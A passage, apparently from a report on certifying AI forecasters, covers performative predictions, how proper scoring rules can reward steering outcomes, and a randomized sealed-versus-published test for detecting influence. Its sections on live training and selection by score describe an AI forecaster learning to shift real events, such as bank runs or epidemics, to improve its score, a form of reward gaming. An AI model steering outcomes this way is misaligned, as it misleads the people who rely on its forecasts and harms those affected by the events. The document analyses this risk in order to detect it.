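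and the index rises to 74.0. That increase is about two thirds of the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters in Harford's figures. An exclusion rate of 3 per cent would look modest beside Metaculus's 8 per cent. Voiding three questions at random would leave the expected score at 0.09.

Each of the seller's complaints may be justified, since almost any question has some flaw in its wording. But the seller has no reason to look for flaws in the questions its forecaster got right.

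Correcting only the misses does less harm if the reviewer is accurate. With 2 per cent of outcomes reversed, the same forecaster would appear right on about 88.4 questions and have an average Brier score of 0.103. Fixing every error among the recorded misses would bring the score to 0.088, slightly better than the true 0.09, because about 0.2 real misses would still be recorded as successes. The larger danger is that a reviewer accepts weak excuses for real misses.

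Voiding every disputed question avoids favouring a particular seller, but it can still remove too many upsets. Traders who lose a lot of money on an upset have more reason to dispute the result than traders who lose a long-shot bet. Removing those questions would inflate the score of any forecaster that had agreed with the market.

Forecasters can also exclude questions by not answering them. ForecastBench originally filled gaps on market questions with the market price, which Karger and colleagues admitted some might call "overly-generous". Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price they saw, so filling gaps with that price would have been too generous. According to Dominus, ForecastBench now requires answers to 95 per cent of questions and fills the gaps with a forecast of 50 per cent.

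Exclusions are safest when made before anyone knows the outcome. Reviewers can read each question when it opens and remove it if they cannot agree on what would count as Yes. For problems that appear later, the certifier needs rules written in advance, such as voiding a question if its named source fails to publish within 30 days. People who have not seen the forecasts should apply those rules to every question, and the credential should list each exclusion and give the score with and without the excluded questions. For a record of 500 questions, the certifier could check every outcome this way. The expert hired by Bosse and colleagues averaged 13 minutes per question, and at that rate the check would take about 108 hours.

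## When a forecast changes the event it predicts

A certifier who has checked every outcome can still misjudge a forecaster whose forecasts influenced those outcomes. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. For example, a forecast of a bank failure is self-fulfilling if it sets off the withdrawals that cause the bank to fail. An epidemic warning is self-defeating if a ministry heeds it in time to prevent the epidemic.

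It is hard to prove that a real forecast changed the event it predicted. In the summer of 2014, one projection was that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015, a gross overestimate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a later account in which the projection served as a "call to arms" and helped trigger the international response. But the projection assumed that nobody would do more to stop the outbreak, so it was not a forecast of what would happen. Nobody can say how much weaker the response would have been without it.

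### Looking for a forecast that survives publication

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem ruled out economic forecasting altogether, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*. He reasoned that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction doesn't obviously help, because people would then react to the adjusted forecast.

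Two 1954 papers showed that the adjustments can end. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which might draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. A public prediction is correct if it matches the outcome after people have reacted to it. For example, a published forecast of 57 per cent is correct if the event has a 57 per cent chance once people have read the forecast and responded. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point in the technical literature.

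Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a pencil line across a square. The horizontal axis is the published probability and the vertical axis is the true probability that results from it, so the two are equal on the diagonal. The line shows people's reaction and runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square. The proof assumes only that this reaction has no sudden jumps, which means the line can be drawn without lifting the pencil. Such a line must touch the diagonal at least once, and every point where it does is a self-consistent forecast.

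The simplest reaction is a straight line. Let p be the published probability and suppose that the true probability after publication is a + bp. The number b is the influence slope, which is how far the true probability moves for each unit by which the published one moves. A self-consistent forecast satisfies p = a + bp, so

p = a/(1 − b).

If the true probability is 0.4 + 0.3p, where p is the published forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4/0.7, or 57.1 per cent. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent would make the true probability 52 per cent. Publishing 52 per cent would raise it to 55.6 per cent, and further corrections would approach 57.1 per cent.

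Finding this number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how much people will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has its own self-consistent forecast. If readers in the example reacted only half as strongly as the forecaster expected, b would be 0.15. Publishing a forecast of 57.1 per cent would then produce a true probability of 48.6 per cent, and the self-consistent forecast would have been 47.1 per cent. A forecaster that had learned to allow for its own influence could therefore become less accurate after receiving a credential, because more people would believe it.

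In some economic settings, no correct public forecast exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Several self-consistent forecasts, or none

A curved reaction can cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecaster publishes the probability p of a bank run. Depositors read it, and the true probability becomes

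p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. If the newspaper publishes 10 per cent, depositors mostly stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 per cent, while publishing 90 per cent makes the chance 90 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is also correct but unstable. Publishing 65 per cent would make the true probability 66.0 per cent, and publishing 55 per cent would make it 53.8 per cent. A forecaster that kept correcting its number would therefore drift to 90 or 10 per cent.

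Elections may have the same structure. *Real-Life Examples* also quotes a paper on election forecasting which found that at least one forecast would, if published, come true without changing who wins. Other forecasts might also come true, but only because publishing them led to the election of a candidate who would have lost had no forecast been published.

Palacio-Vera separates these cases by how people respond to each other. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In Palacio-Vera's model, a group with enough hermits settles into a stable pattern that a forecaster can predict publicly, even without knowing how much people believe the forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.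 A certifier should therefore worry most about events in which people gain by copying each other, such as bank runs and rushes to buy scarce goods.

With some reactions, no self-consistent forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the probability of many cases above 50 per cent, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. The true probability of many cases is therefore zero after any forecast above 50 per cent and 100 per cent after any other forecast, so no forecast can match the probability that results from it.

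The scoring in this example perversely favours a forecast that lets the cases happen over one that prevents them. Announcing a 100 per cent chance of many cases prevents them and gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. Announcing 51 per cent also prevents them and scores 0.2601. Announcing exactly 50 per cent scores slightly better, 0.25, and the cases occur. Few governments react this sharply, but fixed thresholds do exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a set level.

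### Why the best score goes to a different forecast

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the usual scores do not generally reward it. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty splits the expected score into the squared error, (p − q)², and a term for how unpredictable the event is, q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first term. If q depends on p, the forecaster can also improve its score by choosing a p that moves q towards 0 or 1, which reduces the second term. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

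With q = a + bp, the expected Brier score becomes

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

= (1 − 2b)p² + (b − 2a)p + a.

If b is below 0.5, the coefficient of p² is positive and the curve has its lowest point at p = (2a − b)/(2 − 4b). (If this is below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1 respectively.) For a true probability of 0.4 + 0.3p, the lowest point is at 0.625. The forecaster gets its best expected score by publishing 62.5 per cent, which makes the true probability 58.75 per cent. The forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the event slightly more predictable. This improves the expected score only a little, from 0.2449 for the self-consistent forecast to 0.2438.

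If b is above 0.5, the coefficient is negative and the curve has a highest point instead. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6p. The self-consistent forecast, 50 per cent, then has the worst expected score of any forecast, 0.25. Publishing 0 per cent makes the true probability 20 per cent, and publishing 100 per cent makes it 80 per cent. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points, yet they have the best possible expected score, 0.20.

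The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that is certain and wrong, which limits this behaviour but does not remove the incentive for it. In the same example, the best reports under this score are about 16.5 and 83.5 per cent, which produce true probabilities of about 30 and 70 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true belief gets the best expected score. For any such rule, they construct a reaction with a single self-consistent forecast that does not get the best score. When the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0 or 100 per cent. At a self-consistent forecast, the squared gap between the forecast p and the event's resulting probability is zero, and a tiny change in p adds almost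 nothing to it. The same change usually affects the event's predictability more, so moving p in one direction or the other improves the score.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached the same formula for a positive influence slope, where people's behaviour drifts towards the forecast. The forecaster then gains by exaggerating, reporting too high a probability for events that are more likely than not and too low a probability for the rest. Chan also considered the case where confident forecasts make the event less certain, for example because supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win stay at home. In that model, if a candidate would have a 70 per cent chance of winning after a forecast of 50 per cent, the forecaster scores best by reporting about 65 per cent, although the true probability after that report is about 68 per cent.

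Understating a danger can do more harm than exaggerating it. Suppose warnings lead people to take precautions, so that the chance of an epidemic is 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 56.3 per cent would match the resulting chance, but a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 54.5 per cent. Fewer people then take precautions, and the chance of an epidemic rises to 57.3 per cent. In this simple model, the Brier score gives forecasters a small incentive to play down a danger.

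When several forecasts are self-consistent, the score can also favour one of them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the bank example, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But a forecaster that tried only to optimise its Brier score would announce a run with certainty. This would raise the true probability to 94.6 per cent and give an expected score of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best low forecast.

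### How large the distortion can be

For a yes-or-no question with a straight-line reaction, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is

p − q = b(p − 0.5),

provided the report is not 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues give a more general bound. If the influence slope never exceeds L in either direction, the best report under the Brier score is wrong by at most L times its distance from 50 per cent, and so by at most L/2. A forecaster with a slope of at most 0.1 would be wrong by no more than 5 percentage points. If L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the best report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it. For L = 0.1 this is 5.6 points, and for L = 0.3 it is 21.4.

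The table shows the effect on an event whose self-consistent forecast is 60 per cent. A published forecast of 60 per cent always has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

| Influence slope | Best-scoring report | True probability that results | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.5% | 61.3% | 0.239 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.240 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
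| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.040 |

The incentive is very small when the forecast has little influence on the event, but it grows quickly as the slope approaches 0.5. At a slope of 0.9, the forecaster gets an excellent score on an event that would have had a probability near 50% if the forecaster had reported honestly.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible answers, using 1,000 randomly generated straight-line reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors over the five answers) had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. The simulations show that substantial errors are common when influence is strong, but not how common such influence is, because the random reactions were not based on any real forecaster or audience.

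If the certifier knows an upper bound on the influence slope, they can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as they like by changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. When influence is weak, the smallest limit on the error that such a rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the slope.

### What good calibration leaves open

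Certifiers often check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is a sensible test of honesty, but a calibrated forecaster may still greatly influence the events it predicts. Suppose a newspaper covers 100 separate banks that all follow the formula above. If it gives each bank a 10 per cent chance of a run, there will be about 10 runs, and if it gives each 90 per cent, there will be about 90. The forecasts are calibrated in both cases, with a Brier score of about 0.09, but forecasting 90 per cent leads to about 80 more runs.

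Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve calibration when its forecasts influence outcomes, however abruptly people react. This holds even when no single self-consistent forecast exists, because the forecaster can vary its forecasts at random. The method uses algorithms that correct for their past errors. Before each forecast, one such algorithm adds up its past errors for each possible probability, giving more weight to errors from similar forecasts. It then reports a probability at which the errors cancel out. If past outcomes suggest that even 100 per cent would be too low, it reports 100, and if they suggest that even 0 would be too high, it reports 0. Errors therefore cannot build up in one direction. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of its past prediction rules at random for each new forecast. The remaining calibration error falls roughly with the square root of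 the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

The resulting forecasts can be calibrated but useless. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that randomly alternates between 50 per cent and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the errors cancel. Its expected Brier score is about 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50 per cent. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 100 per cent would score 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should sometimes steer events. That doesn't follow for a credential meant to certify skill at prediction, because the 0.01 comes almost entirely from influence.

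Checking calibration does detect some steering. In the example with a slope of 0.6, events that the forecaster called impossible would happen 20 per cent of the time, which should be obvious within a few dozen questions. With a slope of 0.3, the forecaster says 62.5 per cent and the events happen 58.75 per cent of the time. It would take about 700 such questions for that gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the certifier could not tell steering from ordinary overconfidence, because both produce the same pattern.

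Very strong influence is harder to detect from a forecaster's scores. If publishing a forecast always made the event's true probability match it, a forecaster could publish only 0 and 100 per cent and always be right. Its calibration and Brier score would be perfect even if it had no skill. Detecting influence therefore requires comparing what happens when people see the forecast with what happens when they see a different one or none, which takes an experiment or something close to one.

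### Whether real AI forecasters have this incentive

The proofs assume a forecaster that tries to get the best expected score and knows how people will react. Whether an AI forecaster behaves like that depends on how its developer trained it and how others chose it.

Training on past events gives no reward for steering. The outcomes were settled before the system produced its forecasts, so q is fixed and the ordinary proof that honest forecasts score best applies. This follows from the set-up and needs no experiment. Such a system can still be wrong once people start to read its forecasts. If it learned that similar events happen 40 per cent of the time and published that number, a reaction of 0.4 + 0.3p would raise the true probability to 52 per cent, but its training did not reward it for causing that error.

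Many developers will want to retrain their systems as new outcomes arrive. If they treat each batch of outcomes as fixed data and fit the next version to it, the forecasts tend to approach a self-consistent one, as in the sequence from 40 to 52 to 55.6 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes react mildly enough to the forecasts, and Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea to probability forecasts. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson argue that the same happens with training methods that ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome when they adjust the system.

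This kind of retraining removes the reward for steering, but it does not guarantee a good result. In the bank example, a system that began at 55 per cent would move towards 10 and one that began at 65 would move towards 90, only because they started at different points. If people react too sharply to the forecasts, retraining may never settle. In the Covid example, a forecast of many cases would lead to none, so the retrained system would predict none, and many cases would follow.

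Reinforcement learning on live outcomes is more worrying. The system tries different outputs, and the developer's software makes those that earn better scores more likely. If people read the forecasts before the questions resolve, some forecasts will score better because they changed the outcome, and the training will reinforce them. This could happen without the system planning to influence events or understanding that it was doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues support this mathematical argument about incentives with proofs and simulations, but they did not train a forecaster on real events and observe it learning to influence them.

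Live training is probably more likely to teach a forecaster to steer outcomes when the reward for steering is large. If the true probability is 0.4 + 0.3p, where p is the reported forecast, steering improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.001, far less than the chance variation in scores on individual questions. Someone comparing forecasts of 57.1 and 62.5 per cent would need about 61,000 questions with each forecast before the difference in average score reached two standard errors. If the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6p, the gain is 0.05 and about 260 questions would be enough. These figures are rough because a learning system can pool evidence from different questions, but live training would probably seldom pick up weak influence. Many questions also take months to resolve, which is another obstacle to learning.

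A certifier can create the same pressure without training anything. Suppose two forecasters each answer 300 separate questions for which the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast. One honestly reports 50 per cent on every question and scores 0.25. The other is simply overconfident and reports 100 per cent on every question. Its expected score is 0.20, and a certifier that selected the lower score would choose it about 98 per cent of the time. If the true probability were 0.4 + 0.3p instead, a forecaster reporting 62.5 per cent would beat one reporting 57.1 per cent only about 56 per cent of the time, so selection would hardly favour steering.

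These calculations show what selection by score would do if influence were strong. Whether this happens in practice depends on the influence slope during the test, which is probably close to zero for an unknown start-up whose forecasts few people read. The slope could rise once the forecaster has a credential. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the best-scoring report for the event in the table would rise from 61 to 80 per cent. A developer that kept training on live scores, or a certifier that renewed credentials by ranking those scores, would then be rewarding influence that the original test could not have detected.

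## Testing whether a published forecast moved the outcome

 

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a working AI forecaster changed the events it predicted. The closest evidence comes from studies of people's choices in the laboratory, other forecasters' opinions and voter turnout.

### A box game with an AI predictor

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. People had a reason to give up that dollar only if they thought the AI could foresee their choice.

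In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents. In a second experiment with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent did so with an AI and 15 per cent with a random generator. The AI didn't predict anything in these experiments, so the effect came entirely from what people believed about it.

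In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each choice. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take only Box B and that the other 101 would take both boxes. The predictions matched people's choices 50.7 per cent of the time in the first round and 59.2 per cent in the last, although the predictions never changed. By the last round, about 69 per cent of the "both boxes" group were taking both. In the other group, the predictions were right only about half the time.

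Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may simply have learned which choice paid more. Because the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, Box B was empty in every round. People who took only Box B earned nothing, and people who took both earned $1. In either case, the AI's accuracy improved because people changed their behaviour, and an observer who looked only at its score could have mistaken the improvement for skill.

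The game is a poor model of most public events because each player decided the outcome alone and the prediction determined how much they could earn. This is closer to a lender refusing credit to people it expects to default than to a newspaper forecasting whether a bill will pass. Public events usually depend on many people, some of whom may react to a forecast in opposite ways. But the players had no evidence that the AI was accurate, and a credential would provide some, which could make the effect stronger.

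Predictions by human forecasters can also influence people's choices. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, participants gave up the sure benefit in 26.7 per cent of choices when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. A certifier that tests AI forecasters for influence should therefore test human forecasters too.

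### Whether AI forecasts have pulled the crowd

If different AI systems make the same mistakes, people who consult them will all be pushed in the same direction, and their reactions are less likely to cancel out. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors (probability minus outcome) was 0.77, and it hardly changed after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

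Spiro's conclusion that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise is too strong, because measuring two models' errors against the same outcome makes those errors correlate. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 40 and 60 per cent. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The models probably share many mistakes, but fewer than the correlation of 0.77 suggests.

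Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, which tended to lie in the same direction. After allowing for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a movement of only 0.23 points towards the models. The 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the result is compatible with no influence.

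The result is also compatible with some influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give adequate power, but based on the study's standard error, reaching 80 per cent power would take roughly 1,300.

Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, so nobody on Metaculus could have read them in early 2023. The test is therefore valid only if the early ChatGPT would have given similar answers, and adding more questions would not fix this weakness. The test also measures influence on other forecasters' opinions, not on events.

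### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections offer better evidence, because researchers can count how many people voted. Before the November 2026 US midterms, Fortune (2026) reported that local election officials were planning to tell the public that betting odds are not polls or vote counts. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* describes the worry that a candidate's supporters could stay home if they see long odds. The CFTC had raised a similar concern in its court case against Kalshi, but the appeals court found too little concrete evidence for it at that stage, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*.

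The largest measured effect comes from France. Until 2005, voters in its western overseas territories could learn the mainland's presidential election result before they voted. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these voters with those in the eastern territories, who had never had this information. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the west and from 55 to 64 per cent in the east. Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the exit polls had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points.

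This is good evidence that information about a likely winner can keep people from voting, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary forecasts. The French exit polls were usually within a fraction of a percentage point of the final result, so voters were reacting to a near certainty. The western territories also had only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate. Their voters could hardly ever have changed who won, so a forecaster's score on the winner would have been the same with or without the reform.

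Experiments with less conclusive information have produced conflicting results. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed US voters polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reports the opposite result.

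Win probabilities may discourage voters more than polls do, because a small lead in the polls can translate into a very high chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), using a game with 1,171 people. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it did not. Compared with even odds, players voted 3.4 percentage points less often when one side had a stated 70 per cent chance of winning, and 6.9 points less often when it had a 90 per cent chance. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

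Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change the winner. If a forecast discourages both sides equally, the margin stays the same in percentage terms. Suppose a candidate would win by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent with 60 per cent turnout on both sides. To reverse that result, the forecast would have to reduce turnout among the candidate's supporters by about 1.2 percentage points more than among the opponent's. Westwood and colleagues found no sign in their game that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They argue that forecasts may still have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because Democrats saw more of them, which is possible but unproven. Morton and colleagues also found that the people who did vote were more likely to back the expected winner.

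Forecasts can affect financial markets much faster. On the night of the 2018 US midterms, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model had misread partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that betting odds on a Republican win then rose above 50 per cent and that US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A mistaken forecast is useful evidence because the later outcome cannot explain the market's reaction. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them too.

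In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly chose how to disturb prices in 817 prediction markets. The effects of their trades faded but were still visible 60 days later. The trades changed prices rather than the underlying events, but the study shows that one team can run a randomised experiment across hundreds of forecasting questions.

### Why a forecaster's skill is easiest to see in silence

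A teacher warns a student who is likely to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, which makes the teacher look like a poor judge of students. Legal scholars call this the predictor's dilemma. A famous investor can have the opposite problem. Other people copy the investor's purchases, the price rises, and the choice looks wise even if the company is no better than its rivals.

One view is that a prophet's skill can be judged only when nobody hears the prediction, when everyone ignores it, or when the event would happen regardless, as with an eclipse. The prophet must also make many predictions, and must not be able to tell different audiences different things and later point to whichever version came true. On this view, the ideal test would keep the predictions in a closed box until the events were over.

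The argument is right that if a forecaster has published everything, its score alone can't separate skill from influence. But testing only unpublished forecasts is not enough for people who rely on a credential, because they will use forecasts that other people can also see. As the theory of self-consistent forecasts shows, a forecaster could be excellent at predicting what happens when its forecast is withheld and poor at predicting what happens after it is published. A certifier can learn about both abilities by withholding some forecasts and publishing the rest.

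### Publishing a random half

A forecast is sealed if the certifier records it in a way that proves its date and content but shows it to nobody until the question is settled.

1. The certifier chooses the questions, their resolution sources and the categories it will analyse separately, such as elections or company results.
2. The forecaster submits one probability for every question. At the same moment, the certifier records the market price or another measure of what people already expect.
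3. The certifier seals all the forecasts and publishes a digital fingerprint of each one.
4. A public lottery selects half of the questions in each category, and the certifier publishes those forecasts through the forecaster's usual channels.
5. People who don't know which forecasts were public resolve all the questions, and the certifier then opens the whole set.

The fingerprint in step 3 is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different code, so any later change to the forecast can be detected. The file should include a long random password as well as the probability. Otherwise, an outsider could calculate the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

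The lottery that decides which answers are published has to come after the forecaster submits them. Otherwise, the forecaster could be bolder on the questions whose answers it knew would be public. The certifier must also open every sealed forecast, so that a seller cannot submit several versions and reveal only the best.

An outcome agrees with the forecast if the event happens after a forecast above the market price, or doesn't happen after a forecast below it. The certifier compares how often this occurs in the two halves. A skilled forecaster will do well in both, but skill cannot explain a difference between them because the lottery makes them alike on average. The forecasts were probably self-fulfilling if outcomes agree with them more often in the published half, and probably self-defeating if outcomes agree less often there.

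Suppose each half has 390 questions, and the outcome matches the forecast on 195 of the sealed questions (50 per cent) and 234 of the published ones (60 per cent). The estimated effect of publication is then 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 17.

An overall difference of zero would not rule out influence, because self-fulfilling forecasts about shortages could cancel out self-defeating ones about epidemics. The certifier therefore has to test categories of questions separately, and it has to choose those categories in advance. If it divided the questions after seeing the results, it would eventually find some group with an apparent effect.

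### How many questions the test needs

Let s be the share of outcomes that go the forecast's way in the sealed half and r the share in the published half. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each half needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [s(1 − s) + r(1 − r)]/(r − s)²

questions. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. For a shift from 50 to 60 per cent, this gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 questions per half is a sensible target.

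The formula in Gower-Winter and Krempl's *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives a much smaller number, 190 questions per group. But at that sample size the expected result only just reaches significance, so chance variation would make the test miss a real 10-point effect about half the time.

| Shift caused by publication | Questions needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 93 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 |
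| 50% to 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |

A test with 390 questions in each half needs 780 questions, between two and three times as many as Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 bot tournament. That is a lot for one forecaster, but Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment used 817 markets.

The size of the shift depends on how much the forecast differs from what people already believed. If people would otherwise act on the market price, publishing a different number changes the event's probability by the influence slope times the gap between the two. With a gap of 20 percentage points, a slope of 0.5 produces a 10-point shift, which a test with 780 questions would probably detect. A slope of 0.1 produces only a 2-point shift, and detecting it would take almost 20,000 questions. The test can detect the strong influence that badly distorts scores, but it will usually miss weak influence. It will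 also detect no influence if the forecaster repeats the market price, however many people read the forecast.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's own design would need fewer questions, because it assigns the predictions themselves at random. With a slope of 0.3, publishing random forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent would create an 18-point difference, which about 120 questions per group could detect. Honest forecasts that differed from the market by 20 points would create a 6-point difference and need about 1,090 questions per group. But most of the random forecasts would be false, and a certifier that published them would deceive the public and damage the forecaster's reputation. Publishing honest forecasts is therefore better, even though it requires more questions.

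Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a test includes five questions about the same election, publishing one forecast may affect the outcomes of the other four, so the lottery should assign all five to be published or sealed together. If the outcomes within such groups had a correlation of 0.2, the required sample would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 390 to about 700 questions per half.

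Questions that resolve slowly are another difficulty. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that outcomes are available when the test ends, and they note that waiting for every one could take a long time. The certifier should set a closing date for all questions before the lottery. If it analysed only the questions that had resolved so far, it would count events that happened early and leave out many that were never going to happen.

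### Leaks

If people learn the sealed forecasts, the two halves become more alike and the test understates the forecaster's influence. Suppose publication causes a 10-point shift, but a fifth of the sealed forecasts reach the same audience. The measured difference falls to 8 points, and the test needs about 600 questions per half instead of 390.

Exit polls show how hard it is to keep such information secret. Morton and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 of the 59 countries that allowed exit polls banned their publication until voting had ended. French voters got around their country's ban by reading Belgian and Swiss news sites, some of which crashed under the traffic in 2007.

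The company selling a forecaster could leak a forecast without telling anyone, by trading on it. The trades would move the market price, and other people might react to the change. The certifier should therefore forbid the company and its staff from trading on any question in the test. It should also limit how many people can open the sealed files and record who does.

Even if one company seals its forecast, the public can ask another AI system the same question. If the answers are similar, people may already be acting on much the same forecast whether or not the company publishes its own. The test measures only the added effect of this company's publication, so it can find no effect even if AI forecasts as a group have a large one. To measure the combined effect, several companies would have to agree on which questions to seal forecasts for and which to publish them for. This would be hard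 to enforce with models that anyone can use.

### Rare and large events

The most damaging kinds of influence are the hardest to test. If publishing a forecast doubled a bank's risk of failure from 1 to 2 per cent, a certifier would need about 2,300 banks with published forecasts, and as many with withheld ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Few countries have that many banks, and bank failures are not independent. National elections are even harder to test, because the certifier gets only one outcome every few years and cannot both publish a forecast and withhold it from the same voters.

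Results from ordinary questions are weak evidence about questions whose outcomes a forecast could more easily change. A forecaster may have no effect on 700 questions about football and company earnings and still be able to start a bank run by predicting one. The certifier should limit any finding of no influence to the kinds of question tested and the size of the audience at the time.

For rare events, the certifier can look for signs of a reaction before the outcome is known. It could release a bank forecast at a randomly chosen hour and check whether withdrawals, share prices or borrowing costs changed over the next few hours. For an election, it could show the forecast to randomly chosen voters or districts and compare turnout, as Gerber and colleagues did with polls. These measures show whether people reacted, but not whether they reacted enough to change the result. A jump in withdrawals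 would still be a good reason not to count that bank question as evidence of skill.

### Withholding a useful warning

A randomized test requires withholding half of the forecasts, some of which could be valuable. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of an epidemic and that forecast is withheld, people might die who would have lived with a warning. Publication can also do harm, since a forecast of a bank failure might cause one.

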